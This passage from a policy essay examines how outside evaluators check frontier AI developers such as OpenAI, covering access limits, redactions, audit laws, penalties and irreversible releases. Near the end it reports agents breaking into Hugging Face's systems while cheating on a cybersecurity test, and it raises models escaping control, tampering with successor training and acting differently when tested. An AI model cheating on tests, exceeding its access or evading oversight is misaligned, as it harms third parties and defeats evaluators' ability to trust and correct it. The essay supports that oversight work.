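| Transluce | Review OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception | Six weeks from early December; no payment |
| Goodfire | Analyse the inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication |

All four tasks concern how models behave and whether OpenAI would notice a problem. None checks the control groups in OpenAI's misuse trials or its assumptions about competitors' safeguards, so the pilots could succeed completely and still leave the baselines for marginal risk untested. Transluce's task comes closest, because Transluce will judge the quality of a set of internal evaluations.

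The developer also keeps a good deal of control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant further access. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and OpenAI can ask it to redact confidential information. In return, Transluce may report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. Transluce writes that its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

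Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a truly independent investigation would not give the company the final say on so much of it. It also notes that OpenAI admitted METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI voluntarily invited credible assessors, but agrees that the pilots fall short of Altman's pledge.

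Access to staff and messages is particularly important for detecting an inflated baseline. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. According to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that there are no standards for embedded evaluation yet. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless it gets formal confirmation from OpenAI or establishes the information independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

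Under terms like these, the evidence against Rumford's paper mill might never have come out. An embedded evaluator has no power to demand emails or testimony, so it would have to find the manipulation in test records or hope that the company confirmed an employee's account.

Employees might also hesitate to talk. OpenAI dismissed three people in October for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. One of the two says former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

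Refusing payment removes one source of influence but not the evaluators' dependence on access. METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. But Reuters reports that when METR and Redwood Research investigated a serious incident at OpenAI in the summer, they worried that a harsh process might deter developers from inviting outsiders again. They said this concern had shaped their judgement calls in drafting and redacting the report. They also said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions, nothing important to their conclusions had been removed, and they praised the access they eventually received.

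The terms for publishing evaluations were still in dispute in October. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought strict control over what evaluators could publish, partly because they feared that staff would take secrets to competitors. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, criteria and conclusions, but that it kept the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI denied seeking approval of full reports but said it normally redacts confidential information.

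Redactions could easily hide a weak baseline. A company might redact a table of control-group results because it could reveal how to test for dangerous knowledge, or a chart of research speed because it could reveal commercial secrets. If an evaluator could publish only that "the company's comparison was reasonable," readers would have to trust both the company and the evaluator. Apollo's right to explain how redactions affect its conclusions is therefore valuable, even though readers still can't see the redacted evidence.

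### Audits required by law

A law could require outside checks. Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028, which is too late for any model released in 2026 or 2027. A public registry of auditors, as in California's AB 1405, would make it easier to see who does this work and to complain about them. But a developer could still choose the most lenient registered auditor unless a public body assigned one.

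Amodei's proposal for a federal law goes further on this point by requiring tests by government agencies or licensed third parties, according to InfoCom's Greek report *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) adds that the government could block models it judged unsafe. A licensed tester chosen and paid by the developer would have the same conflict of interest as the forest auditor, so much would depend on who appointed the testers. In December 2026 the proposal was an outline in an essay, and Amodei was asking for rules that his own company would have to obey.

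The power to block a model matters because a good evaluation may otherwise change nothing. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may not achieve much if their findings have little influence on developers' decisions. Apollo proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims and publish the results. The wording of those claims would be important, because an evaluator can confirm a company's claim that its model adds no meaningful risk "compared with existing models" without asking whether existing models were the right baseline.

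### How large a penalty would have to be

Penalties deter a manipulation only if the expected penalty exceeds the gain. If G is the gain and q the chance of being caught, the penalty has to be larger than:

G ÷ q

If the developer that could save $50 million by slightly inflating its control group had a 10 percent chance of being caught, deterring it would take a penalty of more than $500 million. If good audits raised that chance to 50 percent, $100 million would be enough. Better access for auditors therefore makes penalties more effective and errors easier to find.

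The offence would still be hard to prove near the threshold, where manipulation is most tempting. A company that gave its control group an extra afternoon could argue that real attackers have plenty of time. The electricity regulator could argue that a mill knew how it normally ran its generator, but a new kind of AI test has no normal control group. A registered plan would help, because departing from it without a good reason is easier to prove than choosing the wrong baseline.

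California sued OpenAI in November 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general described 80 incidents as showing a "loss of control" and accused the company of putting growth and rapid development ahead of safety. A lawsuit of this kind can reveal internal documents that voluntary evaluators never see, although this case isn't about baselines.

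### When the correction comes too late

A carbon registry that discovers an inflated baseline after issuing the credits can still correct the error. If a project has received 1,000 credits too many, the registry can cancel 1,000 unsold ones, or someone can buy 1,000 sound credits and take them off the market. A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the climate about as much wherever it comes from, so total emissions can end up roughly where they should have been. This works only if somebody pays for the correction and any replacement credits are real.

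A developer can't make up for a mistaken release in the same way, because a safer model elsewhere wouldn't cancel the risk. Suppose a company relies on an inflated control group and releases a model that creates a 0.5 percent chance of a catastrophic attack each month. If a better trial exposes the error after six months and the company withdraws the model, the total chance of an attack is about 3 percent. If the company had published the parameters for anyone to download, it could not withdraw them, and the chance would reach about 26 percent after five years.

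The threat of liability can still encourage AI developers to take care. Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable for harm even when they comply with new safety rules, although he doesn't think liability is enough by itself. A company can only pay what it has, so a developer worth $100 billion whose model does $1 trillion of damage would bear at most a tenth of the loss. The bankrupt paper mills showed the same problem on a smaller scale.

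Overly cautious errors are easier to reverse. If a developer sets the baseline too low and holds back a harmless model, it loses income and the public loses the model's benefits for a time, but the developer can release the model once a better trial shows it is harmless. This is the best argument for wide margins and for measuring before release. Amodei proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, though for a different purpose. Novices in Hong and colleagues' trial spent eight weeks in the laboratory, so a developer could run a similar trial during such a wait, but only if it had already recruited the participants and prepared the tasks.

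Testing just before release may also be too late. In July 2026, OpenAI's internal agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A model in internal use might also escape its developer's control or tamper with the training of its successor. Some models may recognise that they are being tested and behave differently.

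Amodei accordingly wants companies to assess risks before they train models or use them internally. But before training, a developer would have to forecast both what its model will be able to do and which other models will exist by the time it is finished. If it predicted that competitors would soon release something just as dangerous, its own model would appear to add little risk, and the assessment would have the same weakness as a forest baseline drawn up ten years in advance. The developer would need to repeat the comparison after training, using models that exist by then, and be prepared to stop if the forecast had understated that risk.
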